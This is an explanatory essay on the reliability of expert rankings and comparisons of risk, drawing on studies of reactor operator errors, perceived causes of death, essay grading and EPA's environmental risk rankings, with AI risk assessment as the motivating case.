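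Bidding repeatedly against other people did not remove the effect of an arbitrary starting price. In another experiment, 53 MIT students bid against each other in small groups to be paid for listening to the noise. Those who had first considered a price of 10 cents bid an average of 67 cents for the 60-second noise, while those who had first considered $1 bid an average of $2.11. Over nine rounds, the bids within most groups moved closer together, but the groups that had seen different prices did not converge. Most groups were therefore moving toward agreement on a price that depended largely on a number the experimenters chose.

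Ariely and colleagues think that people make their first valuation somewhat arbitrarily and then keep later ones consistent with it. If they are right, consistency within one person's answers is weak evidence of knowledge. An expert who has put the risk from system A at about 5% and considers B a bit safer will naturally say 3% or 4% for B. The two figures reflect the expert's opinion that B is safer but add no independent support for it, and their ratio may mean very little.

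Seeing two items together can even reverse how people rank them. Ariely and colleagues describe an earlier study of two political candidates, one who would bring 1,000 jobs to a district and another who would bring 5,000 but had a conviction for drunk driving. People who saw only one candidate rated the first more highly, but people who saw both preferred the second. A conviction is easy to judge alone, while a number of jobs is hard to evaluate without another number to compare it with. An unfamiliar failure rate may be hard to evaluate for the same reason, so a direct comparison can help a judge use information that would otherwise mean little. But it can also draw attention to whichever difference is easiest to see, which may not be the one that matters most for safety.

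### Ranking risks without numbers

An expert may say that A is more dangerous than B but refuse to give a probability for either. Keynes (1921) argued in *A Treatise on Probability* that such a position can be reasonable. One of his examples is a lawsuit over a newspaper beauty contest. Readers voted to select 50 finalists from 6,000 entrants, and a judge was to choose 12 winners from the finalists. One finalist, who had come first in her district, sued because the judge had not given her a fair opportunity to attend the final selection. The average finalist had about a one in four chance of winning. Coming first in her district plainly made her more likely to win than a finalist who had not, but nobody could say how much more likely.

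Keynes thought that some pairs of probabilities could not even be ranked. In one of his examples, three sets of experiments each support a different generalization. The first set contains the most experiments, the second varies the conditions most carefully, and the third supports the broadest conclusion. Keynes saw no way to say which generalization is the most probable. In another example, the barometer is high but the clouds are black. The chance of rain may then be neither above, below nor equal to one half, and a person may as well decide on a whim whether to take an umbrella.

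For Keynes, a comparison is possible when the evidence in one case is the same as in the other with something added. We can judge that a thunderstorm makes a walker less likely to get home alive, because nothing else about the walk has changed. When the two cases rest on different kinds of evidence, there may be no way to compare them. Broad (1922), a philosopher who reviewed Keynes's book, explained that probabilities form several series, which cross at certain points. Two probabilities in the same series can be compared directly, but two in different series can be compared only if both can be compared with one that belongs to both series.

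A comparison can be more reliable than an estimate when the two items share their unknowns. An AI system and a version of it with one extra safeguard share most of them, although the safeguard may also change how the operators behave. It is harder to compare a system that has passed many tests with one whose design is simpler and easier to inspect, because the evidence for each is of a different kind and there may be no clear way to weigh one against the other.

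In 1940, the mathematician Bernard Koopman developed a formal theory of such comparisons. Its basic judgment, as Fine explains in *Logical (Conditional) Probability* (1973), is that one hypothesis, given some evidence, is no more probable than another hypothesis, given other evidence. Koopman set out rules for combining these judgments. For example, if A is no more probable than B, and B is no more probable than C, then A must be no more probable than C. But he did not require people to be able to compare every pair, and he left the comparisons themselves to intuition, on grounds "as much of the aesthetic as of the logical order".

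Koopman derived numerical probabilities from comparisons by assuming that, for any number *n*, there are *n* equally probable and mutually exclusive possibilities, like the tickets in a fair lottery. Suppose an expert considers a catastrophe more probable than winning a 1,000-ticket lottery with three tickets, but less probable than winning it with four. The expert's probability is then between 0.3% and 0.4%, and a larger lottery could narrow the range further. Anyone who could compare a risk with every possible lottery would therefore have an implied number for it, even if they had never thought of one. An expert who can rank risks but has no numbers for them must be unable to make some of these lottery comparisons.

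Bruno de Finetti, an Italian mathematician, required a complete ranking. According to *Ordinal Subjective Foundations for Finite-domain Probability Agreement* (Snow, 2005), he returned to the subject in 1949 in reply to his friend George Polya, who thought that numbers should have little part in describing beliefs. De Finetti proposed that rankings must be transitive, that a certainty must rank above an impossibility, and that nothing may rank below an impossibility. He also proposed that if two events are each incompatible with a third, adding "or the third" to both must not change their order. He conjectured that any complete ranking of a finite set of events that follows these rules fits at least one assignment of probabilities.

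In 1959, Charles Kraft, John Pratt and Abraham Seidenberg proved de Finetti wrong with a ranking that includes four awkward judgments. Suppose investigators know that exactly one of five faults, *a* to *e*, caused an accident, and they make these comparisons:

| More likely | Less likely |
|---|---|
| *d* | *a* or *c* |
| *b* or *c* | *a* or *d* |
| *a* or *e* | *c* or *d* |
| *a*, *c* or *d* | *b* or *e* |

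No probabilities fit these four judgments, even though no row looks absurd and Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg showed that the four can belong to a complete ranking that obeys all of de Finetti's rules. If each event on the left is more probable than the one beside it, the probabilities on the left must add up to more than those on the right. But *a*, *c* and *d* each appear twice in both columns, and *b* and *e* appear once in both, so the totals must be equal.

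Snow uses bets to explain what is wrong with the ranking. Suppose each event pays $1 if it is true. Investigators who prefer the event on the left in every row should expect to earn more from the left column than from the right. But both columns pay $2 if the fault was *a*, *c* or *d*, and $1 if it was *b* or *e*.

*Comparative Probabilities* (Konek, 2019) describes a fix that Dana Scott published in 1964, which replaces the rule about adding a third event with a stronger one. Suppose two lists of statements will contain the same number of truths whatever happens. A person who considers every statement on the first list at least as probable as its counterpart on the second may not then consider any of them more probable than its counterpart. The investigators' ranking breaks this rule.

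Any ranking of separate risks from most to least likely fits some set of probabilities, since one can assign smaller and smaller numbers down the list. The 1959 result is therefore a problem only when people also rank combinations, such as "misuse or an accident" against "a cyberattack or a loss of control". Checking such judgments for circular rankings will not catch every inconsistency.

A set of probability functions can represent the views of an expert who can rank risks but can't put numbers on them. As Konek explains, the expert ranks A above B only if every function in the set does. Suppose an expert thinks that the earlier optimist, moderate and pessimist all gave reasonable estimates for designs A and B. All three put A's risk higher, so the expert can say that A is riskier. But they put A's risk at 0.1%, 1% and 10%, so the expert can't say whether it is above or below 5%. This combination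 of views isn't irrational. The same rule explains why the expert might be unable to rank A against a third design that only some of the three consider safer.

Konek gives several reasons for allowing such gaps. People often have no opinion about which of two events is more likely, such as copper rising above one price or nickel rising above another. When the evidence is thin, having no opinion may also be the right response, and a precise probability would imply information that nobody has. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2023) argue in *The Case for Comparability* that comparative expressions in ordinary language leave no such gaps. On their view, if each of two things can be compared with itself in some respect, one of them must be at least as tall, as good or as likely as the other. They think this principle is needed to explain why several patterns of inference are good.

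An expert may be unable to tell which of two risks is more likely, or whether they are equally likely, even if a true ranking exists. "I can't say" is then an honest answer. Some surveys ask experts to compare risks in pairs, and researchers can calculate a numerical scale from the answers. If the questionnaire doesn't allow "I can't say", experts have to guess about the pairs they can't rank, and readers can't tell those guesses from real judgments.

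## Do experts agree more when they compare failure rates than when they estimate them?

Analysts can build a numerical scale of how likely different failures are by asking a panel of experts many questions of the form "which of these two failures is more likely?" The more evenly the experts split on a pair, the closer the two likelihoods probably are. In *Generating Human Reliability Estimates Using Expert Judgment*, a study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Comer, Seaver and colleagues (1984) built such a scale for mistakes by nuclear reactor operators. They also asked the same experts to estimate the probability of each mistake, so the study directly tests comparison against estimation.

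### From choices to a scale

In an invented example, 20 experts compare three mistakes an operator could make: misreading a gauge (A), turning the wrong switch (B) and ignoring an alarm (C). For each pair, every expert must say which mistake is more likely and cannot call them equally likely.

| Pair | Choices | Proportion | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 15 chose A, 5 chose B | 75% for A | 0.67 |
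| B or C | 14 chose B, 6 chose C | 70% for B | 0.52 |
| A or C | 18 chose A, 2 chose C | 90% for A | 1.28 |

Before combining the answers, an analyst can check whether each expert's choices are consistent. An expert who puts A above B, B above C and C above A has produced what statisticians call a circular triad. Two of the eight ways to answer three pairs are circular, so someone who guessed would produce a circular triad a quarter of the time. With 20 items there are 1,140 groups of three, and a guesser would produce about 285 circular triads. The coefficient of consistency converts an expert's count to a scale from 1, for no circular triads, to 0, for as many as possible.

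Circular triads can occur because an expert is careless, finds the mistakes too similar to tell apart, or uses different standards for different pairs. Their absence is weak evidence of knowledge, because an expert who ranked the mistakes alphabetically would also produce none.

The last column of the table comes from a method that the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927). Thurstone assumed that a judge's impression of an item varies from moment to moment, following a bell curve around an average, and that the judge chooses whichever item makes the stronger impression at the time. The further apart two items' averages are, the more often judges will choose the same item, so an analyst can calculate the distance between the averages from the proportion of judgments that favor each item. If the impressions of all the items vary equally and independently,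 a 50–50 split means a distance of 0, a 75% majority means 0.67 and a 90% majority means 1.28, in units that depend on how much the impressions vary.

The distances rarely add up exactly. Here A is 0.67 above B and B is 0.52 above C, which would put A 1.19 above C, but the direct comparison gives 1.28. Thurstone's method averages out such discrepancies by setting each item's scale value to its average distance from all the items, including zero for its distance from itself. For A this is (0 + 0.67 + 1.28) ÷ 3, or 0.65. By the same calculation, B is at −0.05 and C at −0.60.

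Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed an alternative to Thurstone's method in 1952. In their model, every item has a strength, and the probability that a judge chooses A over B is A's strength divided by the sum of both strengths. The strengths that best fit the table are about 7.9 for A, 2.5 for B and 1 for C. With these strengths, the model predicts majorities of 76% for A over B, 71% for B over C and 89% for A over C, close to the actual 75%, 70% and 90%. On a logarithmic scale, B is 44% of the way from C to A, the same as with Thurstone's method. The choice between the two models usually makes little difference.

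Neither scale measures risk, though. A strength of 7.9 describes how consistently experts choose A, not how many times more likely A is than C. If every expert knew that A was 10% more likely than C, all 20 would choose A, just as they would if it were a thousand times more likely. A unanimous vote would make Thurstone's distance infinite, so Comer and colleagues treat a unanimous vote of 20 experts as a majority of about 98%, which gives a distance of about 2. They advise analysts to keep very likely and very unlikely mistakes in separate sets, because the estimate for an item that everyone ranks first is close to arbitrary.

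To turn the scale into probabilities, the analyst needs anchors, which are items whose probabilities are known or assumed. Comer and colleagues supposed that the logarithm of the probability rises in a straight line with the scale value:

> log *p* = *a* × *s* + *b*

Here *s* is an item's scale value, and two anchors are enough to determine *a* and *b*. Suppose records show that operators misread the gauge 1 time in 100 and ignore the alarm 1 time in 10,000. The line through those two points gives an error rate of about 1 in 1,300 for the wrong switch. If operators actually ignore the alarm 1 time in 1,000, the same votes give a rate of about 1 in 360. With more than two anchors, the analyst fits the line that passes closest to all of them, so an error in one affects the estimates less.

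### Nineteen reactor instructors

*Procedures for using expert judgment to estimate human-error probabilities* (Seaver and Stillwell, 1983) described five ways to obtain these probabilities from experts. Comer and colleagues later tested two of them, paired comparison and direct estimation, with 19 certified instructors who averaged 11 years' experience as instructors or operators. The team preferred instructors to working operators because instructors watch many different people respond to simulated accidents. All 19 worked for General Physics, the company that led the study, so they may have had similar training and shared some mistaken beliefs.

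The instructors considered 35 mistakes in two sets. One set contained 15 failures to manage a whole system, such as failing to reduce the reactor's pressure by hand within 10 minutes when the normal and backup cooling systems are not working. The other contained 20 smaller slips, such as choosing the wrong switch from several that look alike. Each instructor compared every pair within each set, 295 pairs in all, and then marked the probability of each mistake on a scale from certainty down to 1 in 10 million.

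The instructors' direct estimates for the failure to reduce the pressure ranged from about 1 in 10 million to about 1 in 10, a millionfold difference among people with the same job at the same company. They agreed more when they compared two mistakes that differed greatly in likelihood. All 19 thought an operator was more likely to overlook the danger that overheated water posed to an emergency cooling system than to fail to reduce the pressure. Their combined direct estimates for these two mistakes were 7% and 0.07%. But they split nine to ten when they compared the failure to reduce the pressure with the misuse of a backup cooling system, for which the combined estimate was 0.1%.

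Comer and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's coefficient of concordance, which is 1 if all the experts rank the items in the same order and 0 if their rankings show no overall agreement.

| | 15 system failures | 20 smaller slips |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement when comparing | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Agreement when estimating directly | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Correlation between the two methods' results | 0.94 | 0.89 |
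| Correlation of comparisons with the reference handbook | no data | 0.57 |
| Correlation of direct estimates with the reference handbook | no data | 0.68 |

Agreement was higher for comparisons in both sets. Kendall's coefficient is closely related to the average correlation between two experts' rankings, which in these panels was about 0.52 and 0.55 for comparisons and about 0.36 and 0.39 for direct estimates. So two instructors picked at random agreed only moderately, even when making comparisons.

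The coefficient ignores the size of the estimates. To calculate it for the direct estimates, Comer and colleagues converted each instructor's numbers into a ranking. Two instructors who ranked the mistakes in the same order would therefore count as agreeing perfectly, even if one's figures were all a thousand times higher than the other's. The table compares two ways of obtaining a ranking, and instructors agreed more on the order when they compared mistakes than when they estimated numbers directly. The coefficient does not capture the much larger gap between their moderate agreement on the order and their millionfold disagreement about the numbers.

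### Why were the rankings more alike?

The instructors may have agreed more when comparing because they made more judgments and spent more time, even if comparison is not a better kind of judgment. In the larger set, each instructor judged every mistake 19 times when comparing but only once when estimating. A careless choice in one of 19 comparisons hardly changes a mistake's rank, whereas a careless estimate can move it several places. The comparisons also took about 90 minutes, while the direct estimates took about 30, including upper and lower limits for each mistake. The direct estimates might have agreed just as well if the instructors had estimated every probability three times on different days and the researchers had averaged the results, but nobody tried this.

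The instructors also always made the comparisons first. Comer and colleagues chose this order because they thought instructors who gave numbers first would make their comparisons fit them, whereas nobody who compared first could remember 295 choices well enough to make the numbers fit. This was sensible, but it meant that practice and fatigue affected the two methods differently. By the time the instructors gave numbers, they had thought about every mistake many times, which should have helped, but they had also been working for an hour and a half. The study can't separate these effects from the effect of the method.

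The instructors' comparisons were much more consistent than guesses would be, with average coefficients of consistency of 0.89 for the system failures and 0.86 for the smaller slips. For the 15 system failures, 0.89 corresponds to about 16 circular triads (A judged likelier than B, B than C, and C than A) out of 455 possible groups of three. A guesser would produce about 114. The least consistent instructor had 46 and the most consistent had 2. Direct estimates can't be checked this way, because numbers always have a consistent order, even if someone chose them at random.

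Another result suggests that much of the disagreement between instructors was noise. If it reflected settled opinions, instructors who ranked a mistake higher than their colleagues did by one method should also have done so by the other. For each mistake, Comer and colleagues calculated the correlation between the 19 instructors' rankings by the two methods. It averaged 0.56 for the system failures and only 0.36 for the smaller slips. For one mistake, ignoring all of five active alarms, the correlation was clearly negative. The panel's two results still matched closely, with correlations of 0.94 and 0.89, probably because averaging across 19 people removes much of the noise that remains in a single expert's ranking.

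The instructors trusted their comparisons more than their direct estimates. On a scale from 1 (strongly agree) to 6 (strongly disagree), their average response was 2.1 to the statement that they had accurately judged which mistake was more likely, and 3.1 to the statement that their estimates were accurate. But when asked whether each task was easy, they gave similar average responses, 3.2 for comparisons and 3.3 for direct estimates.

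### Which method was closer to the truth?

Nobody knew how often operators made these mistakes, so the study could not measure validity. The best available substitute was a handbook of human error rates by Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann (1983), which gave figures for the 20 smaller slips. The direct estimates correlated with the handbook's figures at 0.68, and the results of the comparisons at 0.57. The text of Comer and colleagues' main volume gives 0.40 for the comparisons, but a table in that volume and two in the appendices give 0.57, so 0.40 is almost certainly a mistake.

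The discrepancy matters because a gap between 0.68 and 0.40 would be strong evidence that direct estimates match the handbook better, while a gap between 0.68 and 0.57 could easily be due to chance with only 20 mistakes. The handbook is also an imperfect standard, since many of its figures rest on its authors' own judgment. Direct estimates might match it better because the instructors and the handbook's authors had similar ideas about typical error rates.

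The anchors affected the results far more than the choice between the methods did. Comer and colleagues converted the instructors' comparisons of smaller slips into probabilities in six ways, using two or four anchors from the direct estimates, the handbook or reactor simulator experiments. The table shows the results for two slips: choosing the wrong valve even though the right one is clearly labeled, and missing one alarm out of ten after responding to the other nine. The ratios were calculated from the study's unrounded scale values.

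| Anchors | Wrong valve | Missed alarm | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two direct estimates | 0.0007% | 4% | about 6,300 |
| Four direct estimates | 0.002% | 6% | about 3,000 |
| Two handbook figures | 0.03% | 25% | about 870 |
| Four handbook figures | 0.01% | 4% | about 260 |
| Two simulator figures | 0.03% | 3% | about 76 |
| Four simulator figures | 0.1% | 0.5% | about 5 |

Every row uses the same choices by the same 19 people. The order of the risks never changes, but a missed alarm is five times as likely as a wrong valve in one row and more than 6,000 times as likely in another. The instructors' direct estimates, 0.04% for the valve and 4% for the alarm, put the ratio at about 100. The paired comparisons therefore did not establish the ratio between the two risks or the size of either. A survey like this cannot by itself support a claim that one system is "ten times safer" than another.

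Extreme anchors caused much of the trouble. The combined direct estimate for ignoring all five alarms was 1 in 500,000, far below anything else in the set, and using it as one of only two anchors lowered most of the other probabilities. The handbook's 25% for the missed alarm raised them. The simulator figures were instead too close together, so the line through them was too flat and made all the mistakes look about equally likely. Four anchors usually worked better than two, and Comer and colleagues recommend using more than two where possible.

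The uncertain anchors also made the final probabilities less precise than the direct estimates. For the smaller slips, the upper end of the statistical range for a direct estimate was 3 to 43 times the lower end. For comparisons with two handbook anchors, it was 70 to 2,500 times the lower end. Most of that uncertainty came from fitting the line to the anchors, not from the instructors' choices.

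Comer and colleagues concluded that the methods differed only slightly and that the choice should depend on practical matters. These mostly favored direct estimation, which needed as few as six experts, against 10 to 12 for paired comparison. The number of comparisons also grows with the square of the number of items, while the number of estimates grows only in proportion. Comparing every item with a few standards, instead of with every other item, reduces the number of comparisons (from 190 to 85 for 20 items and five standards), but the same precision may then require more experts. The abstract and the conference paper *Evaluation of the use of expert judgment to estimate human error probabilities* (1984) also called direct estimation preferable for the quality of its results, not just its ease. The data do not justify that claim about quality, since experts agreed more when making comparisons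 and neither method clearly matched the handbook better.

The study therefore gives limited support to comparison. Paired comparison probably produces a ranking that experts agree on more, though it takes three times as long. An analyst who uses it to get a probability still has to rely on somebody's absolute estimates.

### Judgments that can be checked

People can estimate probabilities well when they learn quickly whether they were right. Stillwell, Seaver and Schwartz (1982), in *Expert Estimation of Human Error Probabilities in Nuclear Power Plant Operations*, reviewed evidence from several professions. In two studies, weather forecasters' probabilities of rain or snow differed from the actual frequencies by an average of 3 to 4 percentage points. The forecasters made such predictions constantly, and their scores affected their promotion. They did no better than other experts when they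 predicted things for which they did not routinely give probabilities. Bankers and stock analysts often did no better than if they had given every outcome the same probability, although stock prices may be too close to random for anyone to predict.

Barry Kirwan (1997) asked 30 British assessors to estimate human error rates for 30 tasks whose true rates were on record. Each assessor used one of three standard methods, and 72% of their estimates were within a factor of ten of the truth. That is crude, but much better than the millionfold spread among the reactor instructors would suggest. Absolute estimates can evidently be useful when assessors have a method and the mistakes are of a familiar kind, but neither condition holds for catastrophes caused by AI.

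Comparisons can also be badly wrong when checked against known figures. In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), Sarah Lichtenstein, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked members of the American public about 41 causes of death. Some people compared causes in pairs, and others estimated how many Americans died from each cause in a year. About 80% of the people who compared accidents with strokes thought accidents killed more, although strokes killed nearly twice as many. Most people thought tornadoes killed more people than asthma, but asthma killed about 20 times as many. Most also thought botulism killed more than lightning, which killed about 52 times as many.

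Most participants got a 50-fold gap the wrong way round, which independent errors would not produce, so they must have shared a bias. Lichtenstein and colleagues thought people judged how common a cause of death was partly by how easily they could remember or imagine it, and tornadoes are more memorable than asthma. Participants' judgments did not improve when they were told about such biases and asked to avoid them.

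The direct estimates had the same bias, and people also overestimated the number of deaths from rare causes and underestimated the number from common ones. Their estimates depended on the example they saw first. People told that 1,000 Americans died from electrocution each year gave lower estimates for other causes than people told that 50,000 died in motor vehicle accidents. But the two groups' estimates put the causes in much the same order. The order was thus more stable than the numbers, as in the experiment with wine and keyboards, but it was wrong about some very large differences.

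The participants were students and members of a civic organization. Specialists in public health would surely have done better, but they could have looked up the death rates or learned them at work. Experts who compare two novel AI systems have no such rates to consult, and they know some of the dangers mainly from fiction and vivid public warnings. They would be in roughly the same position as someone comparing tornadoes with asthma using only memory and the news.

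### Several teams, one plant

Engineers who use probabilistic risk assessment study the plant itself instead of answering a questionnaire, but different teams still produce very different estimates. In the 1980s, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre had 15 teams from 11 countries analyze the same human tasks at a nuclear power plant. Their estimates differed by orders of magnitude, even among teams that used the same method, because the teams made different assumptions about what the operators would do.

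In a later European project, seven teams assessed the same ammonia storage facility. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Kurt Lauridsen, Igor Kozine and colleagues, 2002) compared the teams' rankings of accidents as well as their numerical estimates. The teams differed greatly over how often each accident would happen, but those who based their ranking on probabilities largely agreed on which accidents mattered most. This study is closer to an AI developer's situation than the reactor study is, because the teams worked independently and used the methods professionals use.

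However, some assessors ranked accidents by how bad the consequences could be, without using probabilities. Lauridsen and colleagues found that this could lead to completely different conclusions about which accidents were most important. The teams' agreement therefore depended on answering the same question in the same general way. Rankings by probability and by worst outcome can conflict even when both are correct, because a small leak may be more likely than a burst tank but less deadly. Researchers who rank broader hazards, such as types of pollution, face the same difficulty.

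The probabilistic teams may also have agreed partly because they shared an approach. Engineers often take failure rates for pipes and valves from similar databases, so an error in the data could lead every team to rank the same wrong accident first. The exercise could not show whether this had happened, because nobody knew the facility's true accident rates.

### Comparing school essays

Examiners have tested paired comparison on a much larger scale than risk analysts have. In comparative judgment, an alternative to ordinary marking, teachers read two pieces of work at a time and decide which is better. A model such as Bradley and Terry's then turns their choices into a score for each piece. Supporters argue that teachers can agree which of two essays is better even if some mark severely and others generously.

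A standard measure of reliability in these studies is the share of the variation in scores that the model attributes to real differences between the essays rather than to noise. San Verhavert, Renske Bouwer and colleagues (2019) combined 49 assessments in *A meta-analysis on the reliability of comparative judgement*. They found that each piece of work needed 10 to 14 comparisons to reach a reliability of 0.70, and 26 to 37 to reach 0.90. Comparative judgment can therefore be very reliable, but much of that reliability comes from the number of judgments. The same was probably true of the reactor instructors, who compared each of the smaller slips 19 times.

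Examiners can't compare every pair of essays in a large examination, since a thousand essays form 499,500 pairs. Some systems therefore choose pairs adaptively, matching essays whose scores so far are similar, because comparing the best essay with the worst provides little information. In 2012, Alastair Pollitt, a leading advocate of the method, reported a reliability of 0.96 for a trial with 1,000 children's essays.

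Tom Bramley of Cambridge Assessment argued in 2015 that adaptive pairing makes this statistic misleading. He simulated judges who chose at random and found that the reported reliability could still be high. Suppose 16 essays are equally good and the judges toss coins. The system first pairs the essays at random, then pairs winners with winners and losers with losers. After four rounds, one essay will have won every time and another will have lost every time. From then on, the winning essay is mostly paired with other early winners. It wins about half of those comparisons, which the model scores as a good record against strong opponents. If the pairing were random, the essay would also be compared with early losers and lose to about half of them, and its score would fall back toward the average.

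A better test is to have two separate groups of judges compare the same essays and see how closely the groups' scores match. Judges who chose at random would show no agreement on average, however the essays were paired. The same test would work for a panel that compares failure rates. Comer and colleagues had every instructor judge every pair, so adaptive pairing did not inflate their agreement figures.

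Even a sound reliability figure means something different for essays than for risks. Examiners can't measure an essay's quality without asking readers, so if many qualified teachers independently prefer one essay, that is close to what "better" means. Instructors can agree about a reactor operator's error rate and still be wrong, because the rate does not depend on what they think.

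## What did environmental risk rankings show?

In 1986, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set out to rank problems as different as radon gas in houses, oil spills and pesticides on food. This was harder than comparing the mistakes of one kind of worker, as reactor instructors did, or essays on the same task, as examiners do. The resulting report, *Unfinished Business* (1987), became the model for many later rankings across the United States.

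In *Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency, and Comparative Analysis of Environmental Problems* (1987), Morgenstern, who directed EPA's Office of Policy Analysis, explains why the agency wanted a ranking. It had to administer nine major statutes containing more goals than it could meet, and officials rarely asked whether money for one program would do more good in another. About 75 managers and experts therefore divided EPA's work into 31 environmental problems, mostly along the lines of existing laws and programs. Over about nine months, four work groups each ranked the problems by one type of risk: cancer, other harm to health, damage to ecosystems, or harm to welfare, such as poor visibility and damaged materials. They did not try to combine the four rankings.

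The groups considered only the risk that remained under existing controls. They ignored whether anyone could reduce it and at what cost, whether people accepted it voluntarily, and whether EPA had the legal power to act. Morgenstern says that leaving out whether the risks could be controlled also made the project less threatening to the participants, because nobody could turn the results directly into a budget.

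### How the cancer group reached its order

The group that ranked cancer risks had better data than the other three groups. It collected EPA's existing risk assessments and summarized them on data sheets, one for each problem. It then met, sorted the problems into five categories by consensus, and ranked the problems within each category. The group ranked 26 problems. It found no cancer risk for three others, including global warming, and left out two more to avoid counting the same cancers twice.

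The members had planned to start from the estimates on the data sheets but soon decided they could not rely on those estimates alone, for reasons the top eight problems illustrate.

| Rank | Problem | Estimated cancers per year | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (tied) | Workers' exposure to chemicals | About 250 | 4 of more than 20,000 substances |
| 1 (tied) | Indoor radon | 5,000 to 20,000 | Radon and its decay products |
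| 3 | Pesticide residues on food | About 6,000 | 7 known carcinogens, extrapolated to 200 possible ones |
| 4 (tied) | Other indoor air pollutants | 3,500 to 6,500 | Mostly tobacco smoke |
| 4 (tied) | Consumers' exposure to chemicals | 100 to 135 | 4 of about 10,000 chemicals |
| 6 | Toxic outdoor air pollutants | About 2,000 | 20 substances or mixtures |
| 7 | Loss of the ozone layer | 10,000 extra deaths by 2100 | A very uncertain projection |
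| 8 | Abandoned hazardous waste sites | Just over 1,000 | 6 chemicals at 35 sites, extrapolated to about 25,000 sites |

The estimates alone would have put workers' exposure seventh of these eight problems. The group tied it with radon for first place because nobody had assessed most of the substances that workers handle. Even at the lowest estimate for radon, 5,000 cancers a year, the tie would be right only if the unassessed substances caused 19 times as many cancers as the four assessed ones. That may be true, but nobody could tell from the data sheets.

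Morgenstern describes the same puzzle for toxic air pollutants. EPA had reasonable data on about 30 of them and little or none on hundreds of others. The experts had to decide whether the 30 were more likely to be a small part of the danger or most of it, as they could be if EPA had studied the worst pollutants first.

The group did not treat such ignorance consistently. It raised the rank of workers' exposure because the unassessed chemicals might be dangerous, but lowered the rank of ozone loss, to the second category, because the projections were so uncertain. It noted that ozone loss would rank higher if the projections were correct. Each decision is reasonable alone, but together they mean the group judged the two problems by different standards.

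The errors in the estimates also didn't fully cancel out when the problems were compared. Most estimates of how strongly substances cause cancer came from animal experiments, and EPA's method of extrapolating them to people gave a plausible upper limit rather than a realistic prediction. Exaggerating every risk by the same factor would not have changed the ranking, but the radon estimate relied entirely on human data, and the group thought this difference probably biased the comparison. The assumptions about exposure differed too. For leaking storage tanks, the analysts assumed that people would take steps to avoid the pollution, such as refusing to drink water that tasted bad. They didn't assume this for any other problem, which made the tanks look safer by comparison.

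These difficulties arose because the problems had little in common, so the errors in their risk estimates were only weakly correlated. Comparing two versions of one AI model should cause less trouble, because evaluators can usually use the same tests and assumptions for both. Judging whether AI-assisted cyberattacks are a greater danger than AI-designed viruses is closer to EPA's task.

Morgenstern reports that many scientists in the work groups were disturbed at first by the large gaps they had to fill with judgment, but that participants ended up satisfied with the process and confident in the rankings. The cancer group was more cautious in its own report. Several members feared that numbering the problems would suggest false accuracy, since two or three neighboring problems might be impossible to tell apart. The group also conceded that different members "may well have arrived at somewhat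 different conclusions", though it did not expect the ranking to change dramatically. EPA could have tested that expectation by giving the same data sheets to a second group.

The order also depended on the kind of harm. No problem ranked high in all four lists or low in all four. Indoor radon ranked high for both cancer and other health effects but low for ecosystems and welfare, while global warming, as experts understood it in 1987, was the reverse. Nobody could say which was worse without first deciding how much a damaged ecosystem matters compared with a case of lung cancer.

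EPA's spending did not match the rankings well. It put little effort into radon, other indoor air pollution, the ozone layer and global warming, and much more into hazardous waste sites and underground storage tanks, which ranked medium or low. Its priorities were closer to public opinion, since polls showed great concern about chemical waste and little about indoor air. Morgenstern warns against treating the mismatch as simply a mistake. Some problems, such as industrial pollution of rivers, may have ranked low because EPA had spent so much to control them, and cutting that spending could bring the danger back.

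### What the Science Advisory Board changed

In 1989, William Reilly, the new head of EPA, asked the agency's Science Advisory Board to review the rankings. He also asked it, as far as possible, to merge the two health rankings into one and the ecological and welfare rankings into another. According to the Illinois Municipal Review (1990), EPA's leaders were tired of responding to a "chemical of the month" and wanted to spend money where it would achieve the most.

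The 39 members of the committee of EPA's Science Advisory Board praised the project but doubted much of its ranking. The Board objected in *Reducing Risk* (1990) that the list of 31 problems mixed pollutants, such as those in drinking water, sources of pollution, such as mines, and groups of people exposed to it, such as workers, so one chemical could appear under several headings. Most of the headings were also too broad for anyone to check their ranks rigorously. The Board's health experts questioned whether anyone could rank health risks accurately with the data available.

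The list also had gaps, and judges can't rank a danger that has been left out, however well they compare the rest. EPA had built the list around its own laws and programs, so it included damage to wetlands and other aquatic habitats but left out the general loss of habitats and the decline in genetic diversity. When the Board's ecological experts made their own list without this restriction, they put four problems in the highest category: habitat destruction, species extinction, the loss of the ozone layer and climate change.

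The Board's ecological experts sorted the problems into high, medium and low risk, and chose not to rank them within each group. They expected the four high risks to stay in that group even after the data improved, because all four affected whole regions or the entire planet, would take a very long time to repair and had some irreversible effects. They put oil spills and thermal pollution in the low group. This grouping is more cautious than a list from 1 to 26, because it relies on differences large enough to hold despite sizable errors.

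For human health, the experts named only the four problems for which the data most firmly supported a high rank: outdoor air pollution, workers' exposure to chemicals, indoor pollution, and pollutants in drinking water. Pesticide residues on food, third in the cancer ranking, were left out because the evidence was weaker. Drinking water was included, although it had ranked below abandoned waste sites for cancer. The Board considered all effects on health, including those of lead and infectious microbes, so its list doesn't strictly contradict the cancer ranking. But the two would have given a reader different impressions of whether pesticides on food were a worse problem than tap water.

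### The same risks in a different order

The way an organizer divides a list of risks can change the ranking even when everyone knows the exact size of each risk. In an invented example, indoor air pollution kills 600 people a year in a city, and polluted water kills 400. Outdoor air pollution kills 900, of whom 500 die from traffic fumes, 300 from factory smoke and 100 from dust. Outdoor air pollution ranks first if it is listed as one risk, but indoor air pollution ranks first if traffic fumes, factory smoke and dust are listed separately.

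| Rank | Outdoor air as one problem | Outdoor air as three problems |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Outdoor air (900) | Indoor air (600) |
| 2 | Indoor air (600) | Traffic fumes (500) |
| 3 | Water (400) | Water (400) |
| 4 | | Factory smoke (300) |
| 5 | | Dust (100) |

Both rankings are correct. Outdoor air pollution ranks as the worst problem in one but not in the other, even though the facts about the city are the same. More data would not resolve the difference, because the headings cause it.

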